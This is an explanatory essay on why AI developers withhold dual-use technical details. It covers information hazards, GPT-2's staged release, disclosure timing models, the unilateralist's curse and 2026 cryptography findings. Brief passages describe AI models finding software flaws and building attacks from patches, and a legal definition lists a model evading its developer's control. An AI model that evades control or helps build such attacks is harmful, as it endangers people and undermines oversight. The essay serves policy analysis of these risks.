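# When AI developers withhold technical details for fear of catastrophic misuse

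## What AI developers withhold, and what prompts them to

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of the discoveries, and the names of the algorithms at risk.

Withholding is a developer's choice not to publish technical details that it could publish. AI researchers began to dispute the practice openly in 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. The withheld work is dual-use, meaning it is useful for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. For example, a program that finds flaws in software can help engineers fix them and help thieves break in.

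### When true information is dangerous

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the kinds he lists matter for AI. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a lethal pathogen's genetic sequence or the plans for a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a well-prepared team that knows a fission reaction can drive a bomb may be able to work out the rest. An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public, because pointing out an effective way to do harm saves an attacker from searching for it among countless others, most of which aren't worth the effort.

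*Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) applies this scheme to machine learning, with fake audio and video as its main example. It adds the product hazard, software that someone can use for harm as it stands, and identifies whom each hazard helps. Finished software helps people with very little technical skill. Detailed data, including trained models, helps people who have some skill but no first-rate researchers. Attention helps people who had not realised that the technology could serve their purposes. Publishing a paper without the code is therefore likely to hinder amateurs much more than a state laboratory.

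Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that the remedies can conflict. Keeping quiet reduces an attention hazard, but nobody may pay for defences without some public concern. Anthropic and OpenAI faced this problem in December, when they wanted organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, the newer encryption and signature methods that should withstand quantum computers. They could hardly press for this without revealing to attackers that the older methods had some weakness.

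How much harm counts as catastrophic is partly a matter of convention. California's legislature put figures on it in a 2025 law on the largest AI models, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Under that law a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things in the incident:

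- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft in a human, without meaningful human supervision;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The figures are a useful gauge of scale, but the rest of the definition is too narrow for this subject. A criminal who read a published code-breaking method and applied it by hand would probably fall outside the definition, no matter how much he stole.

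### What a developer can keep back

A single piece of AI research contains many separate things that a developer can publish or not:

- the weights, which are the numbers a model acquires in training and which determine how it turns inputs into outputs (anyone who holds a copy can run the model without asking the developer);
- the code, whether it trains a model, runs one or carries out an attack;
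- the training data, which may be hazardous in itself if it describes, say, toxic molecules;
- the methods, including the instructions that researchers gave to a model;
- the results, such as the details of a flaw;
- the identity of what the result affects, for example a particular program or cipher;
- the date of discovery.

Anthropic and OpenAI gave no specific reason for withholding the date of the discovery. One plausible reason is that a rival could compare the date with public information about the companies' models and estimate how capable a model must be to make the discovery. The date would also show the public how long the companies had known, which could be awkward for them.

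### Content, timing and audience

Ovadya and Whittlestone argue that developers should not treat release as a yes-or-no decision, because they choose what to release, when, and to whom, with many options for each.

Developers can release a complete working system, source code, training data, trained models of varying strength, or only a paper, in more or less detail. They can also decide how much to say about harmful uses. The researchers who developed Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in a video in real time, described their method in a paper but chose not to share their code. Ovadya and Whittlestone observed that three years later nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product, which they thought made harmful use far less likely. Nobody can say how much of that delay was due to the missing code rather than a lack of interest.

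A developer can publish at once or on a fixed later date. Fixed dates are common in computer security, where coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing the details after a set period. A developer can also hold the work and reassess the risk at intervals, such as every two months. Another option, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call "evented release", is to wait for an outside event, such as another group replicating the technology. In a staged release, the developer publishes a system in steps, usually weaker versions first, with a review between steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way.

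Developers can share their work with the general public, with or without a publicity campaign. They can also limit access by approving requests one by one, by auditing people or organisations and clearing them for everything at a given level of risk, or by sharing within an informal circle of research groups that trust one another. Synthesia, a synthetic video company, worked only with clients it had vetted closely.

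The December statement combined several of these settings. The US government received a prompt report. The public was told later, after consultation with officials, and learned only that the weaknesses existed and that the post-quantum standards did not share them. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had openly described two attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Its researchers had used an AI model to find both attacks, one on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK and the other on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Unlike the weaknesses in the December statement, neither attack affected any system in use.

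### Restricted access, trade secrets and state secrets

Restricted access means letting only approved people or organisations use a model or see a finding. A developer that restricts a model may still tell the public a good deal about it. One example from April 2026 is OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. Ostrovsky (2026), in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, reported that it clearly outperformed the company's public models in chemistry and biology tasks, and that OpenAI reserved it at first for "qualified customers". A company can also sell a model to everyone while disclosing almost nothing about how it made it.

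Developers have to make the two decisions together when a model can produce the dangerous detail itself, because keeping an attack method secret achieves little if any paying customer can have the model find it again. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI therefore limited who could see the findings and began to strengthen the safeguards on their commercial and internal models, so that the models would not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

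Trade secrecy has a different purpose, which is to protect a firm's position against competitors. Bostrom accordingly puts the loss of intellectual property in its own category. California's legislature made a similar distinction when it listed the grounds on which a developer may remove passages from a safety document before publishing it. The list names trade secrets separately from cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

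In practice, developers withhold details for a mix of reasons. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, noted that AI groups often left out the models, data and code needed for straightforward replication, often for practical or commercial reasons. They also worried that laboratories could use the danger of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. Withholding looks the same from outside whatever the motive. Who receives the details may help distinguish the motives, because a company has good reason to give them to people who can repair the damage if it fears misuse, but not if it is only protecting a product.

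Under state secrecy, the government rather than the developer decides what to withhold. Events in December 2026 show that it can be hard to tell which of them decided. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that AI companies had been talking privately since the summer with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that makes and breaks codes, about their progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Wheatley (2026) used stronger wording in the title *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, relayed a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused, and that future rules could require security clearances and give the government a first look at findings.

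Anthropic and OpenAI wrote only of "close consultation on what to disclose and when". That may be accurate, but according to VandeHei, the same administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. A company may find it hard to refuse a request from an administration that does this, so the December silence may not have been purely voluntary.

### Restriction before and after publicity

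Sometimes a developer's own assessment of a model prompts it to withhold something. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold on the company's own measure of cybersecurity danger, and that at first only trusted testers would get the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported. A safety report of this kind gives the developer time to decide how to respond before outsiders know about the danger.

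Developers often have to decide what to withhold because something is already public. Once a paper shows that a technique works, its authors must decide what to do with the code. When a leak or news story reveals part of a secret, the company must decide whether to confirm it and how much to add. Even a mistaken rumour can force a decision. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes the week before the joint statement, when rumours spread that AI models were close to settling P versus NP, a famous open problem with large implications for encryption. On the Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on encryption standards for the quantum era, which independent cryptographers judged impractical. On the Wednesday, the NSA called for faster upgrades, citing private disclosures from AI companies, but also joined other US offices in denying any "immediate and widespread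 threat". Cryptocurrency prices plunged. By the Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer stay completely silent, and they confirmed the weaknesses but withheld the rest.

A company that restricts information at that stage is in a weaker position than one that has said nothing from the start, because others already know that the result is possible. Bostrom observes that merely demonstrating that something is possible makes it more likely that someone will try to repeat it. Ovadya and Whittlestone put awareness first among the steps that lead from a capability to its misuse, and by awareness they mean more than having heard of the capability. An attacker may have to convince a superior that the technique justifies its cost, and the word of an authoritative third party helps. Confirmation by two leading AI companies, after a warning from the NSA, is strong evidence of that sort.

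The developer can still protect the work it takes to get from knowing that something can be done to knowing how to do it. Apart from theft or a leak, the main threat to that protection is that someone else will rediscover the withheld result independently. Anthropic and OpenAI say they found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third group with a comparable model could do the same.

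Restricting information late can make matters worse. An adversary who notices that something is being concealed may conclude that it is valuable and devote more resources to it. Bostrom gives the example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book Bostrom calls rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. But he also argues that an idea already in the public domain can do further harm. Each new discussion makes it more prominent, and a developer who declines to add detail to a known danger may still slow some people down.

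### Four questions to put to each case

The cases since 2019 involve very different kinds of information, but they can be compared by what prompted each restriction, who decided on it, who could check it, and how long it lasted.

What prompts a developer to withhold information determines what the developer can still hope to protect. A company that acts on its own test results may be able to keep the idea itself secret, but once the idea has been in the news for a week, the company can withhold only the details.

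It matters who decides to withhold details, because a developer has interests of its own. Google said in 2019 that it reviews research for potential abuse before sharing it, weighing the benefits against the harms and considering how unusual the work is and what could reduce the danger. These criteria are sensible, but Google applies them to its own research. Whittlestone and Ovadya recall that some critics of OpenAI's decision on GPT-2 called it futile or suspected a media strategy to create hype.

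Withholding technical details removes the usual means of checking a developer's claims. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), explained that a complete attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to verify, because the researchers can send over the code and anyone can see whether it recovers the secret keys. For a subtler result, such as one that only speeds up a known attack, a computer-checked proof can help, though human experts often still have to confirm that the theorem was stated correctly. If a company withholds both the code and the proof, the public has to rely on external reviewers who can see unpublished material.

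A restriction can end because the developer publishes, someone else rediscovers the result, or a person who knows it talks. Parts of the same secret can also stay hidden for different lengths of time. In December, the companies refused to name the affected algorithms. Two days later, according to *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026), The New York Times reported that the weakness lay in elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web browsing, messaging and banking apps.

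## When withholding reduces harm: the argument and a worked calculation

Withholding a dangerous detail reduces harm only if four things are roughly true:

- the detail would help attackers more than defenders;
- attackers would not soon get it anyway;
- the developer can keep it secret;
- defenders can protect themselves without its publication.

None of these has to hold perfectly. A secret that lasts three months is useful if defenders need two months to make repairs, and much less useful if they need a year.

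### Whom the detail helps

Computer security researchers who practise coordinated disclosure argue that they should eventually publish the flaws they find, because attackers can discover them independently and defenders cannot fix them without knowing about them. If the same were true of AI research in general, developers would rarely have good reason to withhold anything.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) found that AI researchers had borrowed this reasoning during the dispute over GPT-2. For example, the team behind Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, released its code because it thought malicious actors could easily build their own version and defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders differs from field to field. How much publication helps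 attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, whether they can understand it, and how much else they need before they can use it. How much it helps defenders depends on whether they already know about the danger, how many more people would work on a solution after publication, whether a good solution exists, and how hard that solution is to spread.

Software flaws do well by these criteria. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Locks do badly. In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was for each building to stop using master keys. Nuclear engineering does even worse, because the design of a uranium centrifuge does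 not help anyone protect against a nuclear attack.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI research was often closer to the locks, because AI can imitate people and so exploit social habits that nobody can patch. In one case, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which is too useful to abandon. Automatic detection may not solve the problem. Grover's developers found that when they discarded the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. A detector for faked voices might have to monitor private calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would increase misuse on balance in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

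That conclusion fits voice cloning better than much of what AI developers withhold in 2026. A flaw that a model finds in a web browser is an ordinary software flaw, so the old case for telling the vendor and then publishing still applies. A weakness in a widely used cipher is more like the master key, because many organisations have to replace something.

The attackers who gain most from publication are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone." Publishing ready-made attack code widens the zone to include beginners, and publishing an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had widens it to include very strong research groups.

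### Whether attackers would get it anyway

A common objection to withholding is that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every group could publish because the others will, even if they would all prefer that nobody did. This is good advice for a small field whose members watch one another, but it is less useful if one group is certain to publish regardless. It also does not address attackers who make the discovery themselves, and they limit what withholding can achieve.

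Before AI models could search for software flaws, independent rediscovery seems to have been fairly uncommon. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's record in finding and fixing software flaws, cites an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws each year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that more than one party had discovered 12.7% of the flaws in its dataset, and 21.9% of those in Android. For Android and Chrome, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

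*Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, 2017) gives two possible explanations for a low rediscovery rate. Flaws may be hard to find, in which case a secret is fairly safe. Or they may be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one, in which case fixing any single flaw protects people only modestly.

AI models have probably raised the rate, because people who ask similar models similar questions tend to get similar answers. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported in April 2026 that independent groups using language models were submitting the same flaw while it was still under embargo, the agreed period of silence before publication. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bagnall (2026) estimated that more than one person reports "maybe a third" of the valid security bugs in Samba, a widely used file-sharing program. These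 are two engineers' impressions, and most people who report flaws to maintainers are not attackers. But the two laboratories that separately found cryptographic weaknesses in 2026 also had overlapping findings, on much harder problems.

The necessary tools also spread quickly. Lbath and colleagues compared models on twelve security benchmarks and found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tend to match closed models' scores about eight months later. A developer that withholds a flaw found by its best model should therefore plan for a delay of months.

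### Whether the secret holds

Even a careful developer's secret may leak through theft, a talkative employee or a partner's mistake, and every defender who receives a private warning could also leak the secret.

A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, because it shows which lines of code the vendor changed, and a skilled reader can often work backwards from them. Bagnall points out that language models make this easier, so it matters more that everybody patches at the same time. In demonstrations described by Lbath and colleagues, AI models built working attacks from public patches within hours. But large organisations sometimes need over six months to install a fix on 90% of their computers.

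Actual attacks have not yet sped up to match the demonstrations. Among flaws that attackers exploited soon after disclosure, the median time from a flaw's public record to the US government's listing of an attack stayed at two to five days every year from 2022 to 2026. Still, a developer cannot count on keeping a flaw secret after the patch is out, but it can arrange for as many people as possible to install the patch before attackers have studied it.

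### Whether defenders can act in private

A natural experiment in 2026 provides some evidence on whether private warnings reach enough people and whether vendors hurry without public pressure, both of which sceptics doubt. In April, Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and kept it from almost everyone else. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese firms, and took no longer than before to fix the flaws reported to them. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch, while the number exploited did not change.

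So well-staffed firms can find and fix flaws in their own software without a public release of the tool. The study does not show that their customers became safer, because Mosk could see when a vendor issued a fix but not when anyone installed it. The firms also weren't a random sample, since Anthropic chose them.

Private warnings work less well when the recipient is understaffed. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that various programs reported to them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of the flaws in smaller, curated batches. The batches also differed in severity and age, so size may not be the only reason. Still, sending thousands of warnings to a few volunteers does little to protect anyone.

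### A worked calculation

A simple model shows how these considerations combine. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate for any real flaw.

Suppose attackers who know about an unfixed flaw do harm at a rate of h per year. If the developer publishes, attackers learn of the flaw immediately. Fixes then arrive at a rate of m per year, so the average wait for a fix is 1/m years. Publishing therefore causes an average harm of h/m.

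Suppose instead that the developer tells only the defenders. Fixes arrive at a rate of q, probably lower than m because fewer people are working on the problem and nobody is embarrassing the vendor. Meanwhile, attackers may rediscover the flaw, at a rate of r. The chance that they do so before the fix arrives is r/(r + q). If they do, the harm continues until the fix comes, which takes another 1/q years on average. Withholding therefore costs:

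h · r / ((r + q) · q)

Let m be 4 and q be 1. The average wait for a fix is then three months after publication, or a year after a private warning. Publishing causes 0.25h of harm on average, or three months' worth. Withholding causes 0.17h if r is 0.2 (rediscovery takes five years on average) and 0.5h if r is 1. The two policies cause equal harm when r equals q²/(m − q), which here is 1/3. The developer should therefore withhold the flaw if attackers would take more than three years on average to find it, and publish it otherwise.

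The table shows how much depends on the speed of private repairs. Publishing costs 0.25h in every row.

| Rediscovery rate r (per year) | Cost of withholding, q = 1 | Cost of withholding, q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.06h | 0.01h |
| 0.2 | 0.17h | 0.05h |
| 0.33 | 0.25h | 0.07h |
| 1 | 0.50h | 0.17h |
| 1.6 | 0.62h | 0.22h |

The top row corresponds roughly to the older estimate of 5.7% a year. The bottom row gives r if attackers rediscovered a third of all flaws within a 90-day embargo, a pessimistic reading of Bagnall's remark. With slow private repairs, withholding is better in the top row but worse in the bottom one. If private repairs are twice as fast, withholding is better in every row, because the break-even rate rises from 1/3 to 2.

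Real repair rates cover an even wider range. In figures that Lbath and colleagues collected, maintainers fixed 26% of the reports from syzbot, an automatic tester for the Linux kernel, within 90 days, and 71% of those from OSS-Fuzz, a testing service built into open-source projects' own workflow. At a steady pace, these shares correspond to repair rates of about 1.2 and 5 a year. At 5 a year, private repair is faster than the public repair assumed here, so withholding is better no matter how quickly attackers rediscover the flaw. A developer with a dangerous finding may therefore do more good by sending engineers to help with repairs than by guarding the secret more closely.

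### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out leaks, which have the same effect as extra rediscovery. When r is 0.2, withholding has a modest advantage over publishing, and a leak every seven or eight years on average would cancel that advantage.

The calculation also assumes that no attacker has the flaw at the start. A stealthy attacker may have been using it for some time, and Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that attacks on undisclosed flaws lasted 312 days on average before disclosure. In that case withholding leads to a full year of harm, while publishing still leads to three months. With r at 0.2, a 10% chance that an attacker already has the flaw is enough to make the two policies equally harmful. But a developer that can detect the first attack and publish immediately always does better by waiting, because publication then causes harm only if an attack happens.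 Monitoring for attacks is therefore important to any decision to withhold.

The rate of harm may differ between the two policies. Publishing gives the details to every attacker at once, including beginners, whereas a private rediscovery may give them to only one group. This favours withholding, sometimes strongly.

Some flaws can never be fixed. For these, the total harm has no limit under either policy, but withholding delays its start by an average of 1/r years, or five years when r is 0.2. On these assumptions, withholding always does less harm, which is why almost nobody wants to publish weapon designs.

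Finally, the calculation leaves out the value of the research that publication makes possible. Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude it from their framework, and warn that the general benefits of sharing a technology may outweigh a net loss in security. One such benefit is that outsiders can see what laboratories are working on. Whittlestone and Ovadya add that restricted publication could give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. These harms are hard to measure in the same units as money stolen or lives lost, but they grow the longer developers withhold details and the more they withhold.

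### The unilateralist's curse

The analysis so far covers only one developer making one decision. When several groups hold the same secret, any of them can publish it, so whether it stays secret depends on the group least worried about misuse.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that when any one of several groups can publish alone, too much gets published, even if every group wants only the common good. Suppose that publishing would be harmful, and that each of N groups independently has a probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial. The probability that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With five groups and a 20% chance of error each, that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. To bring the overall risk down to 20%, each group would have to reduce its chance of error to about 4%.

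The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. Laboratories that read the same papers and hire the same people probably tend to make the same mistakes, in which case the risk is between 20% and 67%.

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as a real example. Until the late 1970s, they write, probably only four governments knew how it works, and each had chosen not to tell. The staff of the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and published it. The staff believed that nuclear secrecy kept policy in the hands of a security elite, and they thought this outweighed the risk of helping more countries build the bomb.

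Under the proposed remedy, a "principle of conformity", a group in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. The groups can share their evidence and reasoning, although that may be impossible when the evidence is the hazard. Each group can also adjust its own judgement by asking what it would believe if it were the only one in favour, much as a sensible bidder at an auction allows for the fact that the winner has usually overestimated the prize. In the paper's example, the estimated value an action needs before a group should take it nearly doubles when the number of groups rises from two to four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online commentary, argues that the curse is not a flaw in all collective action, because agents who know they are fallible become more cautious without being told to.

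Groups can also keep their own opinions but hand over the decision, for example to an existing institution or a majority vote. If five groups each have an independent 20% chance of error, a majority has only about a 6% chance of being wrong. If the groups cannot communicate, each can try to imagine how the vote would go. American microbiologists cooperated in 1974 by stopping research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

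By the same arithmetic, requiring everyone's consent can produce too much secrecy. If five groups must all agree before anyone publishes a useful warning, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing, they will block it 67% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the veto in the UN Security Council. They also concede that their principle might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with the same clearance would presumably have voted against it. They answer that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. But the second answer makes the principle rather flexible, since the result depends on who gets a vote. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, observes that people invoke the curse especially when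 they want to stop somebody else from acting.

### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

Physicists faced both problems at the start of the Second World War. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs the events from letters and interviews. In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, learned that uranium atoms could split. He saw that if each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction and a bomb might follow. On February 2 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, the leading nuclear physicist in France, suggesting that physicists might need to keep such results out of print. Enrico Fermi, who was working on the same question at Columbia University, had already said "Nuts!" to the idea of secrecy.

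Joliot's team soon found the neutrons and published. The Columbia physicists found them independently at about the same time, and after a long argument they asked their journal to delay the papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a more careful plan. Authors would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back while cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark exchanged copies. Leading British physicists agreed, and Niels Bohr did too, though he had doubts.

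Joliot refused. He cabled that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, since a news service had reported related work from Washington in February. Smyth's official US history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, also attributes the refusal to a publication that appeared before all the Americans had joined. According to Weart, the French also refused because they believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted by two little-known refugees, feared losing credit and funding for nuclear power, and thought a bomb was many years away. On April 22 they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split, and the Columbia papers appeared as well.

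The paper quickly prompted scientists in Germany to write to two ministries. Lit Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* recounts that a group met under the education ministry on April 29 to set up the "Uranium Club", which was to coordinate German fission research. But the paper also prompted the physicist George Thomson to warn the British government and start experiments.

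This looks like the unilateralist's curse, since one team's refusal was enough to defeat a plan that most of the others had accepted. But Joliot was right that rediscovery was fast, because two groups had made the same measurement within weeks. The French believed, however, that laboratories everywhere were working on the question, when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment. If he had known that, he might have thought secrecy more promising.

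A year later, withholding worked better. Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it a suitable moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction can continue. Fermi wanted to publish, but the senior physicist at Columbia asked him not to. German scientists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Withholding the result also harmed the Allies, because the British dismissed carbon too.

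Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting the element later named plutonium, which turned out to be the easiest route to a bomb. But in June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step in producing it because they had not noticed the connection with fission. Secrecy had made such accidents more likely, because people who do not know what the secret is cannot tell when they are about to reveal part of it.

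The physicist Gregory Breit then arranged a voluntary system that met some of Joliot's objections. Journal editors sent papers on fission to his committee, which released the harmless ones and passed the sensitive ones to a small group. He promised authors that their papers would eventually be published with the original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within weeks the system covered all American fission research, without government participation. By then German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army, and physicists who had rejected secrecy six months earlier now accepted it. Ending the secrecy required another decision, and APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish the withheld research.

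### Silence as a clue

The American silence on fission was so complete that it was itself informative. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for new work on the subject and found none. According to the Linda Hall Library, nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on it for two years. Flerov correctly concluded that there was a secret project, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one.

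His letter may have had little effect. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says that Stalin may never have seen it. A review in The New York Review of Books of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb gives more weight to spies, who had obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. Still, Flerov's inference was sound, and he needed only a library to make it. Researchers give less away if they keep publishing harmless papers, as Breit's committee allowed to some extent, or if they agree on what to withhold before outsiders come to expect a steady flow of results.

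A partial announcement helps rivals more than silence does, because they learn that there is something to find and perhaps where to look. It can still be worthwhile if it makes defenders act faster. In the illustration above, with r at 0.2 and q at 1, complete silence results in harm of 0.17h. If an announcement doubles the rate of rediscovery and has no other effect, the harm rises to 0.29h, which is worse than publishing everything. But if the announcement also raises the rate of private repairs from 1 to more than about 1.4 a year, it does less harm than silence.

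## GPT-2: a language model released in stages

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a sentence or two of text for a page or more. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word, using 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included impressive samples that the staff had chosen by hand. The model usually needed a few tries to produce a good one. About half its outputs were reasonable on popular subjects such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical ones. It also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

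OpenAI published a paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce abuse, spam and fraudulent emails in bulk. The company called this an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit their number at first and give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

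### Four releases in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its release strategy again in six months. It did not announce a plan to publish successively larger versions until May, when, according to MIT Technology Review, it revised its stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's own report on the episode, describes the process as staged from the start, which makes it look more planned than it probably was.

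The four versions differed in their number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up a model's weights. Larger versions wrote more coherent text.

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Published alongside | Main reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper, code for generating text | Researchers could experiment with a weaker model |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data | Many groups could already train something similar |
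| August | 774 million | First version of the report, template contract for research partners | Little evidence of misuse, many useful applications |
| November | 1.5 billion | Program for detecting GPT-2's text, updated report | Text only slightly more credible than the previous version's, no strong evidence of misuse |

Between releases, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each size of the model, how much human help this took, how soon other groups would publish similar models, and what people were doing with the versions already available. Programmers had built code-completion tools on GPT-2, for example, and others had used it in writing aids and games. In August the company said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version led it to reconsider.

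At each step, OpenAI compared the next model mainly with the one already public. This is a sensible way to judge the effect of one more release, but a developer that relies on it alone could end up releasing a dangerous model through a series of small increases that each looked acceptable. A limit fixed in advance would prevent that, but OpenAI did not say, for instance, what level of credibility would have made it stop.

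### What OpenAI and its partners tested

From May, OpenAI shared the larger models privately with outside researchers. It eventually had four partners, and its final report contains results from two of them, Cornell University and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. The template contract required partners to report every four weeks and to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's.

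These terms protected the secret, but they also let OpenAI choose who examined the model and decide what counted as safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access in a staged release. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering findings.

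At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain studied whether readers believed news stories that GPT-2 had written. In their early work, a person picked the most readable outputs, as a propagandist might. According to the appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), the first stage of their research, in July 2019, assigned 125 people to each version of a story about North Korea, including the original from The New York Times. In the August post that released the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI reported that 72% of one group found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for the newspaper's. It said the results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

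A follow-up study used no human editor. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, a program removed stray advertisements, and 200 people per model each read one story. They rated it for believability, accuracy and clarity, and Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score from 1 to 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last two scores were statistically indistinguishable, but Kreps and McCain expected a larger sample to separate them. The full model's best stories also did better than the 774-million-parameter model's best. Many readers noticed errors but explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Some suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that the author wasn't human.

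OpenAI cited the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. The gap is good evidence that releasing the full model added little for someone trying to pass off a single article as genuine. It is weaker evidence about the staged release as a whole, because most of the measured increase had come with the August release. The surveys also did not measure whether the stories changed anyone's opinions or how much money a propagandist would save.

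Middlebury's researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist. They generated about 50 texts from each copy and analysed the vocabulary and topics. The copies quickly learned their sources' terminology and mostly kept to their ideology. So a group with a few manifestos and some technical skill could have automated its propaganda. The researchers did not test whether the generated texts would recruit anyone, or whether they would work better than the original manifestos.

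### Detecting the text and looking for misuse

Software might be able to recognise GPT-2's writing even if readers could not. A simple program that OpenAI published in May could tell the smallest model's text from human text 88% of the time, but the full model's only 74% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. By November, OpenAI had a better detector that was about 95% accurate.

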